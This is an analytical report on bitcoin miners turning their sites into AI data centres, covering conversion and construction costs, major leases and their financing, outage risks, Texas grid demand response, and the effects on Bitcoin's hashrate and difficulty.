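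Riot budgeted $89.8 million for the first 25 MW there, or $3.6 million per megawatt. It also took in $18.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 for fitting out AMD's space. If the original budget didn't include that work, the conversion cost about $4.3 million per megawatt.

Even then, the conversion cost $6 to $8 million per megawatt less than new construction. Reusing mining equipment can't account for a gap that large, because by the Cambridge estimate an entire mine costs at most $1.2 million per megawatt, including the machines that Riot had to remove. Rockdale's buildings may have been unusually good, or AMD may have accepted less backup than other tenants would or paid for more of the equipment itself. Any of these would make Rockdale a poor guide to what other miners will pay.

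品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the construction cost at Corsicana at about $5.5 billion, or $6 million for each of the 910 MW leased. Riot pays $2 million of that $6 million, and the tenant reimburses the other $4 million in stages, using project loans that lenders can't collect from Riot. The total is about $5.5 million per megawatt of grid power, again assuming that the campus still has 1,000 MW.

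Riot is building on new ground at Corsicana, so a complete data centre there should cost $10 million or more per megawatt by VanEck's estimate. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that Riot won't deliver complete data centres. 品傳媒 describes the deal as a lease of land with power, and rent starts within 60 days of each handover. The first 400 MW is due in September 2027, only ten months after Riot announced the lease. A single $400 million building at Corsicana, apparently part of an earlier plan, was allotted 25 months in a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. If this explanation is right, the tenant will pay for much of the building and cooling on top of the $5.5 billion.

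VanEck's figures also need to be converted to grid power before they can be compared with a mine's size. At Hawesville's ratio of IT to grid power, $10 to $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity is about $8 to $10 million per megawatt of grid power.

### How much backup does training need?

Backup is one of the few large costs a landlord can cut. Sullivan said in late 2024 that a design with less backup than Tier III costs a few million dollars less per megawatt, and that customers were content with it. According to Sullivan, a power cut loses only a minute or two of training progress if the model is saved at checkpoints.

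A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose a landlord saves $2 million per megawatt by leaving out generators and spare equipment. At 10% interest over 15 years, that is worth about $260,000 a year. At the market rent that Newkirk and colleagues used, the chips running on one megawatt earn about $16 million a year, or $1,800 an hour. The yearly saving equals what the chips earn in about 144 hours, or six days. A site with an ordinary grid connection should usually lose far less computing time than that each year.

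AI tenants usually demand much higher availability than bitcoin miners do. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that they typically expect at least 99.99%, with financial penalties if the landlord falls short. That allows for about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

Tenants have some good reasons for this. A lease can last 15 or 20 years, and a tenant that uses a site for training now may want to use it for inference later. Even in training, restarting thousands of chips after a sudden stop can take much longer than the stop itself, so frequent short power cuts can waste far more time than the cuts themselves last. Batteries can cover the shortest cuts without generators. Sullivan expects the industry to settle on a mix of standards.

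Long outages are a different problem, and Applied Digital had two within weeks. Its crypto mine at Ellendale, North Dakota, began to lose power on 18 January 2024 and was completely down by the next day. TheEnergyMag's *Marathon’s Bitcoin Mining Host Reports Complete Power Outage* (2024) describes the site as a 180 MW facility that hosted machines for the mining company Marathon, and Applied Digital (2024) listed four hosting customers at the time, all crypto miners. DCD, which blames faulty transformers, presents the outage as a warning about cutting backup at AI data centres, although it happened at a mine. Applied Digital said the outage did not affect the AI data centres it was building, which it had designed for higher availability, according to TheFly's *Applied Digital says Ellendale datacenter re-energized, Garden City down* (2024).

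Power returned to Ellendale in February, but in April Applied Digital was still waiting for new transformers and hoped to reach 65 to 75% of full capacity by the end of May, according to Reuters' *Applied Digital quarterly loss balloons as power disruptions hit data center operations* (2024). The company lost $62.8 million in the quarter of the outage, up from $7 million a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Applied Digital shares fall after power outage dings results* (2024). The outage probably explains only part of the increase, since revenue more than tripled over the same period.

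Checkpoints would have been little help to an AI tenant at Ellendale, because they can't make up for weeks without power. At the same market rent, one month of complete shutdown would cost about $1.3 million per megawatt, as much as leaving out backup saves in five years. Generators could have covered some of the gap, but running a whole site on diesel for weeks is expensive, so spare transformers would have been a better remedy.

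The other outage was a planned shutdown, not an equipment failure. On 14 February, Applied Digital shut down its mining site at Garden City, Texas, so that the local transmission company could work on a nearby switching station. It began to restore power nine days later (Applied Digital, 2024). For an AI tenant, the shutdown would have exceeded the six-day annual allowance by half. A second line from another part of the grid would probably have prevented it.

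Applied Digital's two outages are therefore a stronger argument for duplicate lines and transformers than for generators. The company seems to have bought generators anyway, or at least planned to, although its technology chief had earlier argued for saving money on them. In May 2026 the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality's *Notice of Intent to Issue an Air Pollution Control Permit to Construct* proposed to let the company install 192 emergency generators in Dickey County, where Ellendale is. At 2 to 3 MW each, a common size, they could supply roughly 380 to 580 MW. In 2024 the company was negotiating with one customer over 400 MW of AI capacity at Ellendale, so the generators look like full backup.

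### New buildings on mining land

The AI capacity at Ellendale is in new buildings rather than the old mine. By the autumn of 2024, Applied Digital had broken ground on a 100 MW building (Applied Digital, 2024). In AllMind's *Q3 2024 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call* (2024), the company's managers mention two more to follow. Many of the projects that companies and journalists call conversions also involve new buildings.

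Bizouati-Kennedy found that three of four large leases miners signed in the six weeks to mid-August 2026 involve substantial new construction, though there doesn't seem to be a complete count. One of the four, TeraWulf's lease at the Hawesville smelter, isn't a mine conversion.

Similarly, Riot had leased 1,151 MW of IT capacity by November 2026, but only the 50 MW for AMD, about 4% of the total, is clearly in refitted mining buildings. Core Scientific has probably reused more than Riot. CoreWeave returned to some of the sites where Core Scientific had hosted its mining GPUs, though Sullivan says the infrastructure there now looks very different.

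If a conversion really costs a third as much as new construction, it is odd that miners don't convert more of their buildings. VanEck calculates that Riot's AMD leases will earn 28 to 32% of the construction cost each year, compared with 12 to 15% for typical new sites. One possible reason miners don't convert more is that few mines have buildings worth keeping. A developer that wants hundreds of megawatts for one training cluster may also prefer identical halls designed around its own racks. And a miner that builds next to its old sheds can keep mining until the new halls are ready, although mining earns very little at December 2026 prices.

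## Who rents from the miners, on what terms, and how much has been built?

Few miners can fund an AI data centre themselves, so what they can build depends on who has agreed to pay them, for how long, and on what conditions. They have entered two kinds of business.

In a colocation lease, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips. In one common version, the triple-net lease, the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. A GPU cloud buys the chips itself and rents out their use. It earns several times as much per megawatt as a landlord, but it bears the loss if a better chip makes the old ones less valuable, while a landlord's tenant still owes the same rent.

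### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

Core Scientific, a Texas company that mined bitcoin and hosted other firms' machines, began housing CoreWeave's Ethereum-mining GPUs in 2019. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after bitcoin's price fell, electricity became more expensive, and a large hosting customer stopped paying some of its bills. It kept its mines running and came out of bankruptcy in January 2024 with about $400 million less debt.

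By then CoreWeave was short of power. It rented 16 MW from Core Scientific in March 2024, and in June it signed 12-year contracts for about 200 MW, worth $3.5 billion. CoreWeave agreed to pay about $300 million upfront for the rebuilding and recover it through credits against its rent. Core Scientific, five months out of bankruptcy, would have struggled to borrow that much on its own. Further contracts brought the total to about 590 MW and $10.2 billion by February 2025.

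CoreWeave also tried twice to buy its landlord, Core Scientific. In June 2024 it offered about $1 billion in cash, which Core Scientific's board rejected as too low. In July 2025 the board accepted an offer of CoreWeave shares worth about $9 billion. CoreWeave expected the purchase to save it more than $10 billion in future rent. But CoreWeave's share price then fell, which reduced the offer's value, and some large shareholders in Core Scientific argued that the company was worth more on its own. Its shareholders voted the deal down that October. The two offers were for much the same sites, so most of the ninefold increase in price came from the leases Core Scientific had signed in between and from investors' growing enthusiasm for companies with access to electricity.

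Core Scientific has since found a second large tenant. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that it leased about 530 MW at five sites to AMD for 15 years, for more than $14 billion. Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, expects to hand over the first of that capacity in the first half of 2027 and the last by the end of 2028.

### How Google's promise lets Hut 8 borrow

In December 2025 Hut 8 leased 245 MW of IT capacity at the River Bend campus in Louisiana to the GPU cloud company Fluidstack. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) puts the lease at $7 billion over 15 years, with a financial backstop from Google for the full term. Fluidstack planned to run the site for Anthropic.

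Fluidstack is a young private company, so a bank would take a big risk by relying on it to pay rent into the 2040s. Google's credit backstop, a promise to cover the rent if Fluidstack doesn't pay, removes most of that risk and lets the bank judge the loan largely by Google's finances. When Hut 8 announced the lease, it expected J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs to lend up to 85% of the construction cost.

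VanEck estimates that the cost of capital for a former miner on its own, meaning the average annual return its lenders and shareholders demand, is a percentage in the mid to high teens. With a strong tenant or backstop, it falls to between 6 and 10%. Recent borrowers with such support paid 6 to 7% on their debt.

The effect on profit is large. Suppose each megawatt of a new data centre costs $10 million and brings in $1.5 million a year after running costs, the standard assumptions in VanEck's model. The miner puts in $2 million and borrows the other $8 million, which it repays in equal instalments over 15 years.

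| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment per MW | Left for the miner each year | Return on the miner's $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5% | $0.85 million | $0.65 million | 32% |
| 10% | $1.05 million | $0.45 million | 22% |
| 15% | $1.37 million | $0.13 million | 7% |

At 15% the project is barely worthwhile, and a lender would probably refuse it because a small shortfall in rent would leave the miner unable to repay the loan. The same building is a very good investment if Google backs the tenant.

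Google benefits from helping because it is an investor in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, which need data centers to house them. It can also ask for a stake in the landlord. Asianet Newsable reports that Google gave TeraWulf a $1.8 billion backstop for an earlier set of Fluidstack leases, worth $3.7 billion, in exchange for 8% of the company. Google later increased both the backstop and the stake.

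This kind of backstop protects against a tenant that can't pay. It doesn't help if the landlord fails to finish the building, because the tenant owes little or no rent for Google to cover until the building is finished.

### IREN buys the chips for Microsoft

IREN, a bitcoin miner founded in Australia, buys GPUs itself and sells computing. In November 2025 it agreed to provide Microsoft with computing for five years for $9.7 billion, from new halls with about 200 MW of IT capacity in Childress, Texas. Microsoft agreed to pay 20% of the contract in advance, and IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. In early 2026 IREN arranged to borrow $3.6 billion for the GPUs at an interest rate below 6%. The advance and the loan together covered about 95% of the cost of the Dell purchase.

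The contract brings in about $9.7 million per megawatt a year, roughly five times the rent at River Bend. A rough calculation gives a less impressive picture of the profit:

- After paying for the GPUs, IREN has $3.9 billion left of the $9.7 billion.
- Electricity at $45 per MWh would cost about $0.5 billion over five years, and interest on the loan about $0.7 billion.
- At $10 million per megawatt, the halls would cost $2 billion.

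That leaves around $0.7 billion for staff, maintenance, tax and profit. IREN would still own the halls and many five-year-old GPUs, so much of its return depends on what it can earn from them after Microsoft's contract ends. Renting out the old GPUs at a quarter of Microsoft's price would bring in almost $500 million a year. If nobody rented them, IREN would have taken on a lot of risk for a modest profit.

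Recent prices favour IREN. EconoTimes reports that an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, rented for $3.10 an hour in late November 2026, up about 41%. But a shortage is holding up the price of old chips, and IREN needs it to last into the 2030s.

### Anthropic's leases with TeraWulf and Riot

Anthropic has signed directly with TeraWulf for the former smelter at Hawesville. It is probably also the tenant in two Riot leases, though Riot has described its customer only as a leading frontier AI lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced models. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* says that Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified the Rockdale tenant as Anthropic. 品傳媒 reports that Riot leased Corsicana to the same lab. If both reports are correct, Anthropic has agreed to pay TeraWulf and Riot $56 billion for about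 1,500 MW.

| Site | IT capacity | Initial term | Value over that term | Value with extensions | Planned delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawesville (TeraWulf) | 401 MW | 20 years | $19 billion | $33 billion | Second half of 2027 to early 2028 |
| Rockdale (Riot) | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $16.1 billion | December 2027 to June 2028 |
| Corsicana (Riot) | 910 MW | 15 years | $28 billion | $54 billion | September 2027 to July 2028 |

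The Rockdale figures match those in Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, a notice from Riot's lawyers.

Riot will build a complete Tier III data centre to the tenant's design at Rockdale, whereas at Corsicana it is mainly supplying land and power. The Corsicana tenant owes rent on all 910 MW, however much it uses. Riot expects to keep about 99% of the rent as operating income, since the tenant pays nearly all the running costs. Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, said the structure of this lease was as important as its size.

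On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 signed an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed frontier AI developer for about 200 MW of utility capacity.

That site seems to have come with an unusual cost. American Bitcoin, a mining company of which Hut 8 owns about 80%, had a contract to keep machines in Hut 8's buildings. According to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, Hut 8 amended the contract on the same day and gave notice to remove about 200 MW of machines. Hut 8 could pay American Bitcoin up to $461 million over three years, or $2.3 million per megawatt, nearly twice the highest Cambridge estimate for building a mine from scratch. Because Hut 8 owns most of American Bitcoin, only about a fifth of the money would in effect go to outsiders. The full $461 million is still more than the $400 million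 a year that Hut 8 expects to earn from the new lease.

### How much is running?

One of the two most discussed figures for these contracts is Bizouati-Kennedy's total of more than $114 billion, which comes from a review of company filings and announcements between June 2024 and mid-August 2026. It is the revenue that miners expect over the initial terms of their contracts, which run from 5 to 25 years.

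Riot's Corsicana lease and Hut 8's December lease bring the total to about $149 billion. It could be as high as $168 billion, because the count may have left out Riot's Rockdale lease and a $9.8 billion lease that Hut 8 signed in July. Neither is among the four recent leases that the article describes.

Companies calculate these totals themselves, and outsiders can't always reproduce them. Hut 8 put its contracts at $35.4 billion after the December lease. EconoTimes points out that adding the $7.2 billion lease to the $26.6 billion in Hut 8's previous quarterly filing gives only $33.8 billion.

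The second figure is that about a quarter of the leased capacity is running. It appears in Bizouati-Kennedy's August article, but VanEck had published the same estimate in June, using data from 4 June, so it predates the leases signed in the summer and autumn. VanEck expected the share to fall before it rose, because miners were signing leases faster than they could build.

It has probably fallen since. The table shows what four landlords had promised and delivered by autumn 2026. It excludes Hut 8's December lease and TeraWulf's earlier leases.

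| Landlord | IT capacity leased | Running | Next large delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core Scientific | About 1,120 MW | 485 MW | First half of 2027, for AMD |
| Riot | 1,151 MW | 25 MW | September 2027, at Corsicana |
| Hut 8 | 949 MW | None | 2027, at River Bend |
| TeraWulf, for Anthropic | 401 MW | None | Second half of 2027 |

The 485 MW figure for Core Scientific comes from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026), and the 949 MW figure for Hut 8 comes from a Chinese news report, 中财网's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026). Riot was due to deliver another 10 MW to AMD in November.

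These four had delivered about 14% of the capacity they had leased out, and Core Scientific accounted for almost all of what was delivered. It signed its first big contracts two years before most of the others and had delivered about four fifths of what CoreWeave ordered, so the average is low partly because most of the leases are recent. Hardly any of the undelivered capacity was due yet. The figure for the whole industry is probably higher, because TeraWulf's earlier site and several other companies had capacity running, but it is unlikely to be above a quarter.

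The companies' accounts show that little of the new income has arrived. Core Scientific took in $215 million from colocation in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60% more than in the previous quarter. Riot received about $8 million in rent that quarter, an annual rate of $33 million, and expects more than $2 billion a year once its leases are fully running. Riot's mining revenue fell from $161 million to $116 million because bitcoin was much cheaper than a year earlier, and its profit fell from $104.5 million to $4 million.

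Hut 8's revenue also fell that quarter, and none of its big leases was bringing in rent yet. Hut 8 (2026) said it had made progress by moving its projects towards delivery and securing more funding that would not dilute shareholders. A landlord with signed leases but no finished buildings will report poor results even if everything is on schedule, so investors can't yet judge from the accounts whether the plan is working.

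Miners have had a strong incentive to sign leases before they could build. VanEck found that stock investors valued each megawatt of working power roughly two to five times as highly at companies with leases as at those still looking for tenants. Bizouati-Kennedy argues that investors have in effect already paid for capacity that doesn't exist.

### Raising the money

VanEck estimated in June that the miners needed about $50 billion more than they had in cash to pay for projects due to start within 12 to 18 months. Everything they had planned for the next several years would cost about $221 billion. The $50 billion figure is somewhat too high because it leaves out future income and possible bitcoin sales, but the companies have signed many more leases since.

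They raise the money in several ways.

A miner sets up a subsidiary that takes out loans or issues bonds against one data centre and its lease, as CoreWeave does with its chips. If the debt is non-recourse, the lenders can seize the project but can't pursue the parent company. Riot's managers told investors they wanted tenant-backed loans for about 80% of a project's value, according to MarketBeat.

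**Convertible notes** are bonds that lenders can exchange for shares at a set price. Lenders accept a low interest rate because they profit if the shares rise. When they exchange the notes, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Bizouati-Kennedy cites CoinShares figures from early 2026 that put IREN's convertible notes at $3.7 billion. TeraWulf's total debt was $5.7 billion.

**Bitcoin.** Miners that kept their coins can sell them. NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026) reports that Riot sold 20,264 bitcoins in the first nine months of 2026 for about $1.5 billion, mostly to pay for data centres. That is about $74,000 each. At the price on 5 December, after the crash, the same coins would have brought in about $600 million less. But Daodu's *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* (2026) reports that Riot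 had only 2,418 left at the end of September. These were worth about $105 million in early December, so Riot can't raise money this way again on the same scale.

Riot still has to finance most of the $5.5 billion that construction at Corsicana will cost. Its own share is about $1.8 billion, and project loans are meant to cover the rest. If no lender will provide them, the tenant has to put up the money and recover it through credits against its rent. Riot had about $750 million in cash at the end of September, some of it restricted, so it was roughly $1 billion short of its share. Riot has until July 2028 to finish construction, and rent from the first 400 MW should start in late 2027.

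Riot has to pay for Rockdale as well as Corsicana. Pulse 2.0 reported in August that Riot was relying on a temporary $573 million loan from Morgan Stanley at Rockdale while it finalised a credit backstop from a company with a strong credit rating.

VanEck calculates that recent deals earn yearly returns on construction cost, before financing costs, of between 12% for the least profitable new sites and 32% for Riot's conversion for AMD. The miners charge fairly similar rents, so nearly all of the variation comes from construction costs. Riot expects 33% at Corsicana, probably because the tenant will pay for much of the data centre separately. A landlord that builds a new data centre in full makes a reasonable profit if it borrows at 6%, but very little at 12%.

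Borrowing has become harder since VanEck's report. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese article by 董 that draws on reporting by The Information, describes a $2.3 billion bond from CleanSpark, a miner that is building a data centre for Meta. CleanSpark offered 7.875% interest and promised to repay part of the debt early, but still had to sell the bonds at a 1.5% discount. Meta's good credit would once have satisfied investors, but they now also worried about whether the developer could finish the data centre.

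All four of the riskier data-centre bonds issued since July sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Several large banks had become more cautious about lending to data-centre projects, but no large deal had collapsed. One bond investor said that developers cared more about getting capacity running than about borrowing costs.

At CleanSpark's rate of about 8%, the miner in the earlier example would still earn a return of about 28%, compared with 32% at 6.5%. The companies in real difficulty are those that lack a strong tenant and may have to pay 12% or more.

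### Late buildings, failed tenants and weaker demand

A late building delays the rent, but the miner must still pay interest. On the same assumptions, with a loan at 8%, six months of delay costs about $0.3 million per megawatt, or what the building would later earn in eleven weeks. A miner can survive that if it has some cash and the tenant is willing to wait.

Microsoft can cancel its contract with IREN if IREN misses its delivery dates. Lenders also set deadlines, and Bizouati-Kennedy warns that they won't give a miner extra time just because its grid connection is late. Permits can also cause delays. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on new permits for data centres above 50 MW.

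Delays have already affected one of the most experienced landlords. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late delivering a data centre. Press reports identified the site as Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific was the landlord.

Hut 8's schedule for its December lease looks especially ambitious. The company plans to finish the 200 MW site in the second quarter of 2027, which gives it about half a year to build, and it is doing the construction itself for the first time. The site already has its power connection. Chief executive Asher Genoot argues that speed increasingly sets companies apart when infrastructure is scarce. If Hut 8 finishes on time, the project will be some of the best evidence so far that a working mine can save a developer time.

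Higher building costs may threaten miners more than short delays. If construction in the example ran 20% over budget and the miner had to pay the extra $2 million itself, its return at 8% interest would fall from 28% to 14%.

Tenants can also try to get out of a lease. 董 describes how Oracle sent a developer in New Mexico a force majeure notice after power for the site was late, claiming that events beyond Oracle's control excused it from its obligations. The lenders believed that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came. No miner was involved, but lenders have responded by examining the terms of such contracts more closely.

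If a tenant fails, the miner's losses depend partly on whether another company has guaranteed the tenant's payments. Google would pay at River Bend, but Core Scientific has no comparable protection for most of its current income, which comes from the heavily indebted CoreWeave. If CoreWeave failed, Core Scientific would have to find another tenant for the buildings, which might not be hard while power is scarce.

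Anthropic is a larger concentration of risk because it appears to account for about a third of the value of all the miners' announced contracts. 董 reports that the company lost $42 billion last year and had promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing and infrastructure. It has since gone public, so it has more money to meet those promises, but it can keep them all only if its revenue continues to grow very quickly.

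A fall in demand for AI would reach the GPU clouds first, as soon as their contracts ended. Landlords have leases of 12 to 20 years, and their tenants owe rent even for space they don't use. In the example, a landlord that borrows at 8% could lose 38% of its income from the building and still pay its lender. But tenants are most likely to fail in a slump, when buildings are hard to let and other landlords are also looking for tenants. The landlord could not easily go back to bitcoin, because it would have sold or moved its mining machines years before.

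## What happens to the grid and to Bitcoin when mines convert?

When a mine's owner removes its mining machines to make room for AI hardware, the grid loses a customer that could switch off within minutes. Bitcoin loses some hashrate, at least until someone plugs the machines in elsewhere.

### How miners earn money by switching off

Adjusting electricity use to suit the grid is called demand response. Texas, a centre of American mining, gives miners three ways to profit from it.

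The simplest reason for a miner to switch off is to avoid expensive power. At the average hashprice of March 2026, one megawatt of Antminer S21s earned about $74 an hour, so a miner paying the market price saved money by switching off whenever a megawatt-hour cost more than that. A miner that has bought power in advance at a fixed price can switch off and sell the power back at the market price, keeping the difference.

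Miners can also avoid paying for transmission lines. A large customer's transmission charge for the coming year depends on how much power it draws when demand on the Texas grid peaks in each of the four months from June to September. In recent years the charge has been roughly $60,000 to $70,000 per megawatt. Nobody knows in advance when demand will peak, so miners switch off on every hot afternoon when a peak looks likely. Even 100 hours off would have cost a mine running S21s only about $2,900 per megawatt in lost margin at the March hashprice.

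The third source of income is ERCOT, the grid operator, which pays some customers to be ready to cut their demand. In August 2023, during a heatwave, Riot mined 333 bitcoins, worth about $9 million. It reported another $24 million in credits for power it did not use and $7 million from demand response programmes.

### How Texas mines responded to prices

In *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, Majumder (2026) tested how dependable this flexibility is, using confidential hourly data from ERCOT on large flexible loads in three zones of Texas in 2021 and 2022. Most of these loads were probably mines.

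Majumder compared load between noon and 7 pm from June to September with load at all other times, adjusting for weather, the calendar and the growth of mining. Load during those summer hours was about 9% lower in 2021 and about 39% lower in 2022.

Measuring how mines respond to prices is harder, because mines that switch on can push up the price of power. Majumder therefore used instrumental variables, outside factors that move a price without otherwise affecting the mines. The instruments were wind generation for the power price and the bitcoin price for hashprice.

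Mines ran at almost full capacity while power was cheap and began to switch off above a certain price. Above that price, a 10% rise in the power price cut load by about 5% when hashprice was low (an elasticity of −0.5) and by about 3% when hashprice was at its median. When hashprice was high, load hardly responded to the power price.

Peak charges had a separate effect. Majumder's estimates imply that, at the median hashprice and after allowing for the price of power, miners used about 56% less power in the grid's busiest summer daytime hour of a month than in its quietest. This response was also weaker when mining paid well.

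The 39% figure is less reliable than it looks. Only one of the three zones has data for the whole summer of 2022, so the two summers don't cover the same mines. The study also uses logarithms, which give very heavy weight to hours when a zone's load fell to zero. In a zone that normally draws 100 MW, a complete shutdown in one hour out of 28 would produce the 39% by itself, even though average consumption would fall by less than 4%. The real drop in megawatts was probably between those two figures.

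Hashprice in the study was mostly above $100 per PH/s per day, compared with less than $30 in late November 2026, even before bitcoin's price crashed in December. Machines have become more efficient since the study, but by much less than hashprice has fallen, so miners should now switch off at far lower power prices. That is of limited use to a grid operator, because a mine that is already off because it can't cover its power bill has no demand left to cut in an emergency.

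### When an AI tenant moves in

At the market rent that Newkirk and colleagues used, one megawatt of AI chips earns about $1,800 an hour, more than 20 times as much as the S21s. A tenant would gain from switching off only in the rare hours when power costs more than $1,800 per megawatt-hour, in a market where Texas caps the wholesale price at $5,000. Switching off for 100 hours to avoid the summer peaks would also make little sense, because the tenant would lose $180,000 per megawatt to save at most $70,000.

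Suppose a 1,000 MW mine used to cut its load by 39% on summer afternoons, when the grid was under most strain. It drew 610 MW at those times, while an AI campus of the same size would draw close to 1,000 MW. Converting the mine would therefore require about 390 MW more generating capacity, even though nobody has asked for a new connection. If the mine used to shut down completely at the peak, converting it would require about 1,000 MW more.

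In return, the campus would pay $60 to $70 million a year in transmission charges, much of which the mine had avoided and left to other customers. Steady demand is also easier to plan for than demand that depends on the price of bitcoin.

The strain will vary by region. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that data-centre demand in 2030 will equal less than 10% of generating capacity in Texas but nearly half in Ireland. They count only six big technology companies, so their figure for Texas is probably too low, as ERCOT itself expects much more demand from AI and mining.

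### Can AI data centres switch off as well?

AI sites can also adjust their power use somewhat. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI controlled a cluster of 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre, slowing or pausing jobs whose owners had agreed to wait and leaving urgent ones alone. It cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during high demand on the grid, and the jobs still met their agreed performance limits. Google has also signed agreements with American utilities to postpone some of its AI work when power is short.

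The Phoenix result shows the method works, but the cluster was thousands of times smaller than the campuses miners are building, and the company that ran the trial sells the software. A mine, by contrast, can cut nearly all its load for as long as necessary.

A modest cut may be enough, though. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up just 0.25% of their possible yearly consumption at the hours of greatest strain, equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown. For an AI developer earning $1,800 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $40,000 in revenue per megawatt each year, whereas a year's delay in getting connected would cost about $16 million per megawatt. So AI companies won't switch off because of power prices alone, but they should be willing to do so in exchange for an earlier connection.

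Backup generators make this easier still, because a data centre can disconnect from the grid and keep its chips running. This reduces demand on the grid as much as switching off would, but diesel generators pollute and their permits usually limit how long they can run.

### Does a mine's grid connection allow a firm load?

The effect on the grid depends on what the utility approved. If its engineers assumed the site might draw its full load at any hour, an AI tenant needs no more from the grid than the mine was entitled to. If they approved the site on condition that it switch off when power lines or plants are short of capacity, the owner will probably need a new study and perhaps new equipment. There seems to be no public count of how many mines have each kind of connection.

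Texas passed a law on large loads in June 2025, but it does not affect most existing mines. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets standards for new or expanded connections at sites above 75 MW. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, commit money to the lines they need, and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state. If a site has enough backup generation to cover half its demand, ERCOT can order it to use that generation or cut its load during an emergency.

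A separate rule lets utilities cut off large customers before the grid fails. According to Utility Dive, data centres must accept this when ERCOT orders emergency cuts, but only if they connected after 31 December 2025. A mine that connected earlier and converts to AI without requesting more power therefore appears to escape both sets of obligations, which makes an old mining connection more valuable than a new one of the same size.

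The law also creates a service that pays large customers to cut demand with at least a day's notice. The service excludes anyone who already responds to wholesale prices, which rules out most miners, but an AI data centre with generators could qualify. The law orders a review of the transmission charges that miners avoid by switching off when demand peaks.

Texas has since become more cautious about new connections. In June, Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that data centres made up almost 90% of the requests. By August the queue had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, though most of those projects will surely never be built. That month the governor ordered an audit of every data-centre request in the queue. Owners who fail to disclose their finances, water use and effects on the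 community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The governor also paused new data-centre connections during the audit, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

In September the state's utility commission adopted standards milder than its draft, without a non-refundable connection fee and with more time for projects to start drawing power. The commission can still be strict in individual cases. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) describes a July order that requires an AI site to cut its load rapidly in grid emergencies and limits how far it can take part in demand response programmes.

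New York has gone further, pausing permits for data centres above 50 MW for one year. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 was the first in the country to cover a whole state. It is unclear whether a mine that already draws more than 50 MW would need a new permit to take AI tenants. If not, the pause protects former miners there from new competitors.

### Why Bitcoin keeps running with fewer machines

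If a tenth of Bitcoin's mining machines shut down overnight, blocks take about 11 minutes to find instead of ten. After every 2,016 blocks, which normally take two weeks, the software compares the time they took with the time they should have taken and adjusts the mining difficulty to match. Here it lowers the difficulty by about a tenth, so blocks take ten minutes again and each remaining machine earns about 11% more bitcoin than before.

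Difficulty also rises when hashrate grows. In late November 2026 hashrate rose by 7.8% to 1,033 exahashes per second (EH/s, or million TH/s), and difficulty rose by 7.61% a few days later. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) calculates that this cut the bitcoin earned by each unit of hashrate by 7.08%. Transaction fees could have offset some of this loss, but they were adding only 0.61% to the fixed reward.

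Difficulty is a good measure of the past year because it smooths out the luck in daily hashrate figures. The first three readings below come from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) and the last two from 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). The right-hand column is the hashrate that would produce one block every ten minutes at that difficulty.

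| Date | Difficulty | Matching hashrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2025 (record) | 155.97 trillion | 1,116 EH/s |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 trillion | 894 EH/s |
| October 2026 | 148.36 trillion | 1,062 EH/s |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 trillion | 965 EH/s |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 trillion | 1,039 EH/s |

Measured hashrate followed a similar path, falling 17% from a peak near 1,085 EH/s in October 2025 to an average of about 903 EH/s in the first two weeks of August 2026. By late November it had recovered most of the loss, but the analytics firm Glassnode found it was still about 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual decline since China banned mining in 2021.

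A lower hashrate makes Bitcoin somewhat cheaper to attack, since an attacker needs to control more than half of it. But the hashrate is still far higher than it was at the end of 2024.

### Conversions or the bitcoin price?

Bizouati-Kennedy presents the fall in Bitcoin's hashrate to 903 EH/s as a sign of mines converting to AI, but Glassnode says the bitcoin price and low hashprice led miners to switch off inefficient machines. Glassnode's explanation fits the evidence better.

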